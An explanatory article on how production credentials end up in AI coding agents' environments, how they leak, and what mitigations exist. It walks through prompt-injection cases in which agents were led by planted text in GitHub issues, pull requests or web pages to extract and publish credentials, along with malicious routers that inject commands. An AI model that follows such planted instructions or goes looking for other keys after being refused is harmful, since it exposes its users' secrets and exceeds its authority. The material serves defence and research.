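# Standing production credentials in AI agents' environments: how secrets are exfiltrated and what can replace them

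## What is a standing production credential, and why do agents hold them?

A standing production credential is a password, key or token that opens a company's live systems and keeps working until someone turns it off. Ordinary software has used such credentials for decades, for example to back up a database every night or install each new version of a website. Companies now also give them to AI agents, many of which write code, run commands and operate services. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports from an industry survey that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, while four in ten have not yet worked out how those agents log in.

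A thief can copy such a credential and use it from somewhere else, or the agent can use it to do damage that nobody asked for.

### One small task, step by step

Suppose a developer runs a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column to the customer table. It stops halfway with an error, so the developer asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it.

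The model only takes in text and outputs text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. It assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read at each step: the developer's request, the project's general instructions, and a list of tools. A tool is an operation the harness can carry out at the model's request, such as reading a file or running a command. The model first outputs a request to open the migration file. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, opens the file, and adds the contents to the context. The model then outputs a request to run the migration on a test database. The command fails, and the harness adds the error message to the context, from which the model can infer that two columns share a name. The model edits the file and runs the command again through the harness, and the migration succeeds.

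Some harnesses run these commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent's code can reach. A strict sandbox might hold only a copy of the code and a disposable database. Without a sandbox, the commands run on the developer's own machine and can reach everything on it.

A credential is a value that proves to a system that it should accept a request. The migration program needed a password to connect to the database, and it found one in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts and that its child programs normally inherit. The model had no part in choosing that password. If the variable holds the test database's password, a mistake takes a few minutes to fix, but if it holds the password for production, meaning the live systems and data that customers depend on, the same command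 alters customers' records. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) sorts the weaknesses of coding-agent set-ups into six recurring patterns, one of which is routine development sessions that can reach production without crossing any explicit boundary. A software update rarely fixes this weakness, because the problem is what the agent can reach, and every component may be working as intended.

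### Four properties that decide how dangerous a credential is

Credentials differ in how long they last, what they permit, whether they work for anyone who holds them, and whether a person sees them in use.

A standing credential stays valid between tasks, either until someone revokes it or for so long that its expiry makes no practical difference. Many keys never expire, but web credentials often have a set lifetime. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard by which a user lets one service act on an account at another, an access token grants a certain scope of access for a certain duration. The sample token in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) expires after 3,600 seconds, after which the server refuses it. Access can last longer than that hour, because the sample also includes a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token.

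Agents accumulate standing credentials easily. In *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it*, Ramnath (2026), writing for the password company 1Password, which sells an alternative, observes that people's accounts close when they leave, and that people change their passwords when they hear of a breach. Nothing comparable happens to an agent's account. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a twelve-week study by the security company Arrakis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. Of these agents, 19% used keys that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configuration. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access. That figure includes a few agents that run only once a quarter, but 44% had not run for 180 days.

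Scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential permits. The migration task needs permission to change one test database. An administrator's password would also work, but it would let its holder delete every database the company has. Scope tends to widen over time. In a history that Ramnath presents as typical, an account starts with read access to a staging database (a rehearsal copy of production), then gains write access for a new workflow, a credential for the deployment system, and finally a key to production monitoring. Each addition is sensible, but no team ever approves the total. Ramnath does not measure how common this pattern is.

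Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", without further proof of identity. Their specification gives a server three error codes for rejecting a request, which cover malformed requests, tokens that are no longer valid, and tokens whose scope is too small. None of these codes covers a valid token used by someone who shouldn't have it. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to pull data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

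The last property is supervision. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" for the entity that receives permissions in a computer system, and treats it as the unit of accountability. An agent that uses an employee's key has no principal of its own. Nudge Security, a company that tracks the AI tools its customers use, found many such agents. It warns that the logs then show the employee instead of the agent, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Someone who reads the log later cannot easily tell which of the two deleted a record, and there may be nobody reading it while the agent is running.

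The worst credential on all four properties never expires, grants access to everything, works for any holder and is monitored by nobody. Improving one property does not make up for weaknesses in the others, because they guard against different things. A short lifetime and a restriction to one holder mostly protect against theft. They do little to stop an agent from misusing its own credential in the middle of a task, when the credential is still valid and the agent is its intended holder. Narrow scope limits the damage in both cases, as does a person monitoring the credential's use if they can step in quickly enough.

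### How agents come to hold them

The simplest way for an agent to get a production credential is to run under the developer's user account. Systems such as Unix decide who may open a file by checking the account behind the request, and every program that a developer starts normally runs under the developer's account. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a comparison of the main ways of controlling access on a computer, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) wrote that they knew of no system based on access control lists (lists, one for each file, of the accounts that may use it) that treated individual running programs as separate parties. The operating system therefore does not distinguish the agent from the person who launched it, and the agent can read any key that the person's account can read.

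Anything the developer adds to the agent gets the same access. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17,022 skills, downloadable packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Many agent frameworks run these scripts directly on the user's machine, where they can read environment variables and configuration files and use the network without anyone authorising access to each credential.

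The same arrangement exists in office software, without a developer or a laptop. Employees now build agents inside sales databases, project trackers and automation tools. In Nudge Security's data, the median organisation with any agents had seven. Some of these platforms give the agent its own account, but often it uses its creator's API key or OAuth grant, so an agent built by a sales manager can reach whatever the manager can. An agent may also keep the same access after its creator moves to another job in the company.

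Agents also get keys from the CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and deploys software. The pipeline needs keys to deploy. If whoever configures it supplies those keys to the whole job as environment variables, the step that runs the tests gets the same keys as the step that deploys. An agent added to the test step to repair failures can then change production. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats the pipeline as an amplifier of an agent's privileges. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes basing permissions on the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline.

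Developers also sometimes paste in whatever key is at hand when an agent stops because it lacks access. Making a narrow key takes longer and requires knowing in advance which operations the job will involve, which is hard to predict for an agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents are valuable because they can execute tasks flexibly, so developers expose a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Pasted keys can end up in code that other people download. Chen and colleagues found 107 skills in which developers had carelessly hardcoded a credential, and 72% of the hardcoded cases bore signs of AI-assisted development, which suggests that coding tools are helping to spread the practice.

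### Least privilege

Computer security has had a rule against this for half a century, the principle of least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The standard version, from Saltzer's 1975 paper with Schroeder, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (the page is reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). The paper's main reason, which doesn't mention theft, is that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves investigators fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege.

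Saltzer searched Multics, an early operating system shared by many users, for violations of the rule. He found no case in which the rule seriously conflicted with the system's purpose, and he thought most violations came from short-term programming convenience. That explanation still fits the pasted key and the pipeline that gives every step the same variables, since in both cases someone could have set up narrower access but didn't.

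Least privilege also fits agents less well because "the job" is vaguer. When the developer asks for the migration to work, nobody knows yet how many files the fix will involve or whether it will require checking the database's settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* addresses this by dividing least privilege into several levels. In the migration, the agent would see the tools for reading files and running tests, but no deployment tool. It could call a tool only when the current step required it. A database command would go through only if it named the test database. The harness would strip sensitive fields from the output before the model read it. If the agent handed part of the work to a second agent, the second would receive no more authority than its part required.

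Every limit of this kind will sometimes stop a legitimate step, and then somebody has to extend the permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how a narrow grant with approval for each extension shifts the burden to the user, who is likely to agree to broad increases to get on with the work. One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but when people approve nearly every prompt, an approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the request.

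### Ambient authority, and programs that act on what they read

The database password in the migration example came from the agent's environment, and security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File permissions in Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. An agent's ambient authority likewise comes from where it runs, regardless of what its user asked for.

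The standard illustration of the danger is Norm Hardy's 1988 story of the confused deputy, which Miller and colleagues retell in simplified form. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable program) has permission to write to a file called BILL, where it records charges. Users can also name a file to receive debugging output. One user names BILL, and the compiler overwrites the billing records, because the permission it was given for billing also lets it write debugging output there. If the compiler had one key for billing and used a separate key from the user for debugging output, the user's key would not have opened BILL.

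Giving an agent its own credentials does not fully prevent it from becoming a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become one if it tries every key on its ring to open a door. An agent that is refused access, searches the project for another token and tries that one does the same thing, even though it has technically selected which authority to use.

Companies could tolerate all this in fixed programs, up to a point. The nightly backup program may hold a key with far too broad a permission, one that could delete every table, but for years nothing happens because no line of the program deletes tables. Anyone can check what it will do with the key by reading its code. When fixed programs did fail in the way Hardy described, the opening was specific, such as a file name in the compiler's case, and a programmer could close it.

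No such code stands between an agent and its key. The model generates the agent's next command, and its output depends on everything in the context, including a file the agent opened a moment earlier. This allows prompt injection, in which someone puts text into material the agent will read and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that coding assistants are natural targets because they routinely read specifications, issue threads and code comments, many of which strangers can write in. The same weakness exists without an attacker. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* attributes both cases to agents using real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated, and concludes that better detection can reduce the risk but not remove it.

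Software projects make the judgement harder because their documentation is full of real commands that readers are supposed to run. The notes beside the failing migration might advise wiping the database before trying again. A colleague may have written that in good faith with a test copy in mind, and following it may be the quickest way to finish the task. But if the environment variable holds the production password, following the same advice could wipe the production database.

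## Where do secrets sit in an agent's environment, and who can read them?

The migration program in the earlier example found its database password in an environment variable, but the machine probably held other copies. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from machines that installed the infected packages. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, analyzed the collected data in its yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It found 33,185 different secrets across 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of those secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, editor settings, build output and tool caches.

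These machines are not a fair sample of developers' laptops, because all of them had installed an infected package and 59% were CI/CD runners, the machines that run pipeline jobs. The malware also did not reach the folders where agents keep their memory, which probably lowered the count.

### Environment variables

Child programs inherit environment variables, so a developer who sets a key in a terminal and starts an agent there passes the key to the harness. The harness passes it to every command it runs, and a test command passes it to every helper program the tests start, including code from packages the developer has never read. A harness can remove variables before it starts a command, but somebody has to decide which ones the command doesn't need.

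On Linux, a program can often read an environment variable it did not inherit. Linux provides a folder of files for each running program, and one of them contains the environment the program started with. Any other program under the same user account can normally read that file, and so can the machine's administrator. The file still shows the original value even if the program deletes the variable after starting. If a developer sets the production password in one terminal window and runs the agent in another, the agent can therefore normally read the password unless it runs in a sandbox or under a different account.

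### Secrets files

Developers who don't want to set keys by hand put them in a text file, usually named .env, which the program loads when it starts. Cloud providers' command-line tools keep their credentials in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and the keys for logging in to servers are usually in another hidden folder there. Every program running under the developer's account can read all of these files. A harness that confines the agent to the project folder keeps it out of those hidden folders, but .env is normally inside the project, so the agent can still read it.

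Many projects list .env in a .gitignore file, which tells the version-control system Git to leave .env out of the project's recorded history. As NHIMG's *Why do .gitignore rules fail as a secrets control for coding agents?* explains, this affects only what Git tracks. The agent can still open .env.

When many secrets are stored in one file, whoever needs one of them also tends to read the rest. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that came to light through AI Scout, a product of the security company NordLayer. A quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate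 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. The assistant then warned that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them.

This case shows that secrets can be exposed without an attacker. The engineer's request was ordinary, and a file containing only the GitLab token would have kept the production passwords out of those ten sessions. A single case from a vendor can't establish how often this happens.

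### Version-control history

Git saves each recorded version of a project as a commit, so a key that a developer commits and later deletes remains in the earlier commits. A colleague who copies the project normally gets its whole history, and an agent working in that copy can search the history with ordinary Git commands. Overwriting the history on a public site doesn't reliably remove the key either. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the researcher Sharon Brizinov went through every forced overwrite on public GitHub since 2020, recovered the commits that developers had tried to remove, and found secrets in them that earned $25,000 in bug bounties.

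GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly rise it has recorded. The rise comes from people publishing more code: commits grew by about 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. About 1.28 million of the new secrets were keys for AI services, up 81% from 2024. The total doesn't measure how many of the secrets open production systems. GitGuardian rates about 10% of working secrets as low-impact, such as tokens for test environments and accounts that reach only trivial data.

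GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history), compared with 5.6% of public ones. Carelessness may not explain the whole gap, because the internal repositories presumably belong to organisations that asked GitGuardian to scan them, and they may be larger and older than the many small experiments on public GitHub. The internal figure is still more relevant to agents at work, because companies send them to work in internal repositories.

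People also paste secrets into workplace tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, often while fixing an urgent problem. In 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organisations, the secret appeared only in such tools. An agent with permission to search the company's chat can find any secrets posted there.

### Tool and server configuration

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, such as one that queries a database, and the harness starts it using the settings in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, 14% of the exposed secrets were connection strings for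 PostgreSQL databases, which normally contain the address, user name and password together.

The developers who wrote these files were often following set-up guides. GitGuardian points to popular guides whose examples put the API key in the command that starts the server, or in a list of environment variables in the same configuration file. A key in the command is more exposed, because on a standard Linux system every account on the machine can see the commands that started other programs. In a study of downloadable agent skills, Chen and colleagues found 110 instances in 77 skills of credentials passed through command arguments and similar channels. They add that some agent frameworks also log the arguments.

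The key in an MCP configuration file is meant for the server. But if the file is on the developer's machine, the agent can usually open it like any other file, and then the model has the key too. A server that runs on another machine can keep its key there.

Some developers also put keys in the instruction files that tell an agent a project's rules. *The New .env* reports that the security company Radware searched public GitHub projects for these files and found hundreds with a live password or access key in plain text. The harness normally loads such a file into the context at the start of a session, so the model receives the key even if the task doesn't require it.

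### The cloud metadata service

A machine that a company rents from a cloud provider can obtain credentials without storing any. The provider runs a metadata service at a fixed network address that only the machine can reach. A program on the machine sends a request to that address and receives a temporary credential for the role the company has assigned to the machine. The program can then do anything the role permits, such as reading the customer database.

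By default, any program on the machine that can open a network connection can make this request, whatever user account it runs under. File permissions don't prevent this, and neither does running the agent under a separate account. A network rule that blocks the address for the agent's commands helps, as does a role that permits very little. Programs inside a container, a lightweight form of isolation, can often reach the service too unless the operator prevents it. Amazon's newer version of the service requires the caller to fetch a session token first, which defeats many attempts to trick a web server into forwarding a request from outside. It doesn't stop an agent's command, which already runs on the machine and can fetch the token itself.

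The credentials usually expire within hours, but the program can request new ones at any time. An agent running on the machine therefore has, in effect, standing access for as long as the machine keeps its role.

### One key, followed through a session

Suppose the migration now fails because the program cannot log in to the database. The agent needs to know which setting the program reads, and the quickest way to find out is to open .env. The harness adds the file's text to the context, including the password, although the agent needed only the variable's name. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, describes how the agent can then copy a key into a generated configuration file, a test or a commit, because nothing distinguishes the real value from the placeholder that belongs there.

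Most agents use a model that runs on its provider's servers, and the harness typically resends the context to those servers at every step. If the password enters the context at step 4 of a 40-step session, it goes out in up to 36 more requests. Encryption protects it in transit, but the provider's servers need the readable text to run the model. Any gateway that a company uses to switch between providers also handles the readable text. How long these parties keep it depends on the contract and the settings. A company that runs the model on its own machines avoids sending the password outside but still has the copies that the harness makes.

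The harness usually saves a transcript of the session on disk so that the developer can resume it later. Some agents also write notes to memory files, which the harness loads into the context of later sessions. A password saved in one of these files re-enters the context in the next session, even if the developer has removed it from .env. If the company records its agents' activity in a central logging system, the people who maintain that system can read any production passwords in those records, even if they were never meant to have them.

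Before the agent opened .env, the company could have restricted the password to the migration program by running that program under a dedicated account and making the file readable only to that account. But operating system permissions apply to files and programs, and the system does not track text after a permitted program has read it. Once the password is in the context, it is part of the input for everything the model generates next, which may include a command, a code comment, a web request or a message to another agent. No permission check separates one part of the context from another. An attacker can exploit this by planting text in the context, but an ordinary mistake can also expose the password.

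A harness can search the model's output for the password and remove it, as many pipelines do with known secrets in their logs. This catches only exact copies of values the harness has been given, so it misses a password that a command has encoded or split in two. It also cannot remove copies already sent to the provider in earlier requests.

### Skills that print their keys

Chen and colleagues measured how often downloadable skills leak secrets this way. On 12 February 2026 they took a snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP, which listed 170,226 skills, and drew a random sample of 17,022. They searched the descriptions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, each carrying a unique marker so that they could recognise it wherever it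 turned up.

The researchers ran each skill three times normally and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it processed. They kept a skill in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the normal runs or at least one of the hostile ones. That left 1,427 skills, and three of the researchers compared each one's behavior with its documentation by hand. They judged 907 harmless, mostly because sending the credential was part of the skill's advertised function. The remaining 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues in total. The researchers classed 83 of these skills as malicious and attributed the other 437 to negligence.

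The negligent skills accounted for 1,371 of the issues, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) came from programs that printed secrets or otherwise exposed them in their output. Programmers often print a value to check it while testing, then forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent framework captures everything a script prints and puts it into the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token after logging in, so the model received a token that lasts one hour and another that can renew it.

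The term "exploitable" needs qualification. The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials during normal execution, but its breakdown of the test runs supports only 283, which leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 qualified because they leaked when the researchers had planted hostile text. The study also counts a secret as leaked as soon as it reaches a channel that the skill neither declares nor needs. For most of the printed secrets, that channel was the context of the user's own agent, and whether an outsider sees them depends on what happens to that context afterwards.

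The 3.1% figure is more likely too low than too high for this marketplace. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and missed cases where a script first copies the secret to another variable. Each test run ended after two minutes. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

After the researchers reported the 107 skills with hardcoded credentials, most of the developers removed the secrets, but the same values remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of the projects made by other people. Deleting a secret from the original project doesn't remove it from the forks, so only revoking the credential makes every copy of it useless.

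### Commands saved with their passwords

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a permission rule in a settings file in the project folder. Some rules cover a general pattern, such as any test command, while others record the exact command. If that command contains a password, the password is saved in the file in plain text.

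In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 public copies of these files on GitHub, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122, or about one in 93, contained at least one secret. They held 1,379 different secrets in total, including 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's current models and attributed it to the harness, which saves the command whichever model produced it.

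A wider search of older versions of the file, shared settings and saved transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Menow's *Claude Code* warns against adding the two totals because the searches overlap. It also notes that Apiiro identified secrets by their format and surroundings and did not test them. One organisation confirmed that its key had been live, but nobody knows how many of the others were.

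When Claude Code creates the file, it adds an exclusion rule to the developer's personal Git settings to keep the file out of Git. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that the rule exists only on that developer's laptop, so a colleague who copies the project to another machine does not get it. The rule also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

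Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that because of this exclusion, the exposed files must have been created and checked in by hand. Apiiro's data make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, the commit that changed the file listed Claude as co-author, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. This means the agent was often involved in the commit, though the label doesn't show whether the developer told it to include the file.

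The same file also gets into published software. The security company Lakera found it in 428 of about 46,500 npm packages, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. This rate is much higher than Apiiro's, but the two companies searched different collections and may have counted secrets differently, so neither figure measures the risk for an average user.

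Ordinary scanning tools miss many of these secrets. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, and both missed 215. Such tools look for a provider's known prefix or a long random string, but a database password in a command may be an ordinary word. Chen and colleagues recommend that the framework remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model reads it, but a filter that relied on the same patterns would presumably miss many passwords too.

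Developers can keep the password out of the saved permission rule by having the command refer to an environment variable. The shell fills in the value when it runs the command, so the rule contains only the variable's name. The program still receives the password, and so does anything else that can read the program's environment.

### Does the assistant cause the leaks?

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the public commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Docker attributes the higher rate to how agents handle .env files. Help Net Security blames the speed of AI-assisted work, which creates credentials faster than companies can manage them, and calls the problem "architectural".

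Claude Code's commits may have contained more secrets simply because they were longer. GitGuardian's own data show that, from April onward, commits co-authored by Claude Code were about twice as long as the others. If secrets occur at the same rate per line, a commit twice as long will contain twice as many. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits. By December it had fallen to 13, about the same as for human developers, and the difference in length had disappeared too. GitGuardian links the fall to a new model released in late September. Better models may have contributed, but shorter commits would also have lowered the rate. Either way, a fall this large within four months suggests that the higher rate was not inherent to AI-assisted work.

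The figures are also inconsistent. If 3.2% of commits over the whole year leaked a secret, the average must be at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, yet the worst month had 31. GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the people who use it. GitGuardian recognises Claude Code's work by a co-author line in the commit, so a commit without that line counts as human even if an assistant wrote all of it. People who use an assistant may be newer to programming, or more often at the start of a project, when they are connecting new services and handling many keys. Chen and colleagues found that 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials showed signs of AI assistance, but they don't give the percentage for skills without hardcoded credentials. If that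 is also 72%, their data show no link between AI assistance and hardcoded credentials. To isolate the assistants' effect, researchers would have to give comparable developers the same tasks with and without an assistant and count the secrets per line of code.

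## How does a secret get out?

A secret gets out of an agent's environment only when three conditions hold at once. First, some program or model in the environment must be able to read the secret. Second, there must be a cause, something that makes the program or model read the secret and send it on. Third, there must be a channel, a route by which the data can reach someone not entitled to it.

In the migration example, the password in .env is readable, and the agent's web access is a channel. The developer's request isn't a cause, because fixing a migration doesn't involve sending the password to anyone. But suppose the agent searches for the error message and opens a page where a stranger has planted instructions for AI agents. If the model follows them, all three conditions hold, even though the agent has gained no new permissions.

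The best-known cause of leaks is text planted where the agent will read it. A secret can also leak through malicious code in a package, a malicious service between the agent and its model, or a direct request from someone who shouldn't have access to the agent.

### Planted instructions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that prompt injection works because everything a model reads ends up in one sequence of tokens (small units of text), and models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. Their output also varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time.

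Attackers can easily plant such text in public software projects. On GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and some maintainers have agents that respond automatically. These agents often run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. A stranger's post can start the agent with nobody watching, on a machine that may also hold cloud credentials and the tokens for publishing the project's packages.

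In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack pattern that worked on three vendors' agents. Guan named it "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the usual term for how attackers direct machines they have broken into. The attacker needs no server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen secrets (Techzine, *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*).

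SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the three cases. Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security flaws, but a pull request's title made it run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action disclosed a full API key after reading an issue and its comments. GitHub's Copilot agent starts only when a maintainer assigns an issue to it, but this is a weak safeguard. The researchers hid their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer could see a normal request and assign it.

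According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, the stolen credentials were the ones maintainers had configured to run the agent. A maintainer who would never give a review agent the production password may still supply the API key for the model without considering that the agent can read it.

Planted text can also reach an agent on a developer's machine. Willison (2025) relays a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor. The researchers planted instructions in an online integration guide, a kind of page developers routinely ask agents to consult. The agent collected credentials and code from the project, then used its browser tool to send them to a malicious site.

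These were all demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often thieves succeed, but thieves are trying. Microsoft began its own research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations it describes, which affect projects that run Claude Code in GitHub Actions.

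### Code that reads secrets by itself

On 28 May 2026 a single attacker published 14 malicious packages on npm within four hours. Their names imitated well-known search and configuration libraries, and several listed the genuine project's address as their own. Microsoft's security researchers found that each package contained a script that npm runs during installation, so the attacker's code ran before any program had used the package.

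The code ran with the permissions of whoever installed the package. It looked for AWS keys in environment variables and requested temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service, including its newer version. It took npm publishing tokens, which would let the attacker add malicious code to the victim's own packages. It also took tokens for HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing secrets, and tried to read the contents of Amazon's equivalent in more than 16 regions. Moving passwords from .env to such a store therefore does little good if the machine also holds a token that opens it.

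A model that recognised and ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft, because no model takes part in it. The agent only has to install the package, a routine step in coding that many developers would let it take without asking for approval. Scripts in malicious skills, such as those Chen and colleagues found, can steal secrets in the same way.

Microsoft advises developers to turn off installation scripts. That would have stopped these packages from running automatically when installed, but a package's code can also run later, when the project uses it. Monitoring the network during installation helps less than it once did. Early versions of the malware contacted the attacker's server to download the program that stole secrets. Later versions already contained that program and downloaded only Bun, a legitimate tool for running JavaScript, from GitHub.

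### A dishonest router

Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router handles a request and why the agent has to trust the router's operator. The agent sends its request with a credential that the router issued. The router chooses one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then relays the answer and records the usage for billing. The whole exchange passes through the router as readable text, and the agent cannot tell whether the answer it receives is the one the model produced.

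The operator can use this position to copy any secret that appears in the context, which changes nothing in the traffic and leaves no trace on the developer's machine. The operator can also add a command to the model's answer, and the harness then runs it as if the model had requested it. The added command can read secrets that were never in the context.

To find out how often this happens, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops for *Your Agent Is Mine*, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent decoy credentials through the routers, including AWS keys that would reveal any use. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen routers used the AWS keys, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks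 in the LLM routing layer* adds that all 17 were free. A follow-up paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), reports that 18 routers, about 4% of those tested, abused credentials.

The sample consists of free services and routers from online marketplaces, so the 4% is weak evidence about gateways that large companies run themselves or buy under contract. Even for the services sampled, the figure is probably too low. An operator who stores stolen keys for later, or who recognises a decoy, would have passed the test. Some routers also altered commands only under certain conditions. According to Help Net Security, one began doing so only after 50 requests, and another did so only in sessions where the harness ran commands without asking the user.

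A router can leak credentials even if it is not malicious. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys, and the traffic that reached them exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They counted 401 sessions already running without approval prompts, so no person would have checked an injected command before it ran.

The same researchers evaluated three defences that a developer can install: a gate that blocks any command its policy doesn't permit, a screen for unusual answers, and a log that nobody can alter afterwards. These can stop or expose an injected command, but they don't prevent the router from copying what the agent sends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* addresses the copying by running the router in a sealed area of the processor, where the customer can verify its software. Connecting directly to the model's provider removes the router, though the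 provider still receives the context.

### Plain requests to an exposed agent

An agent takes requests from whoever can reach it. If a company makes an agent with production keys available through a web page and forgets to require a login, any visitor can ask for the keys or the data they unlock, and the harness treats that visitor as the user. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the security risks of AI assistants like OpenClaw* lists exposed dashboards among the security problems of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs around the clock and connects to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The remedy is ordinary access control, which must be applied before the model reads anything.

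Access control is harder when the agent's job is to serve strangers. Microsoft found an attacker experimenting on a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where a bot read each new issue and tried to resolve it. The bot could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. The attacker filed what looked like a feature request, with precise steps for changing a page. The bot prepared the change, which contained hidden code. If anyone had merged it, the code would have stolen site visitors' session tokens.

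Microsoft recommends that a project's instructions tell its agent to treat the contents of issues as data, never as commands. That suits an agent that only labels bug reports. For this bot, a narrower set of tools would have helped more than a stricter prompt, because its job was to do what issues requested. The attacker didn't need to override its instructions, and a model that ignored every request in an issue would have been useless to the project.

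### The channels an agent already has

People tend to picture exfiltration as a connection to a suspicious server. For a coding agent, many everyday operations also move text to a place where other people can read it:

- **Web requests.** An agent that can look up documentation can also send data, because the address it requests can itself contain the data.
- **Public comments.** A review agent has to post its findings, and on a public project anyone can read them.
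- **Logs.** The pipeline records what its programs print, and the log of a public project may be open to outsiders.
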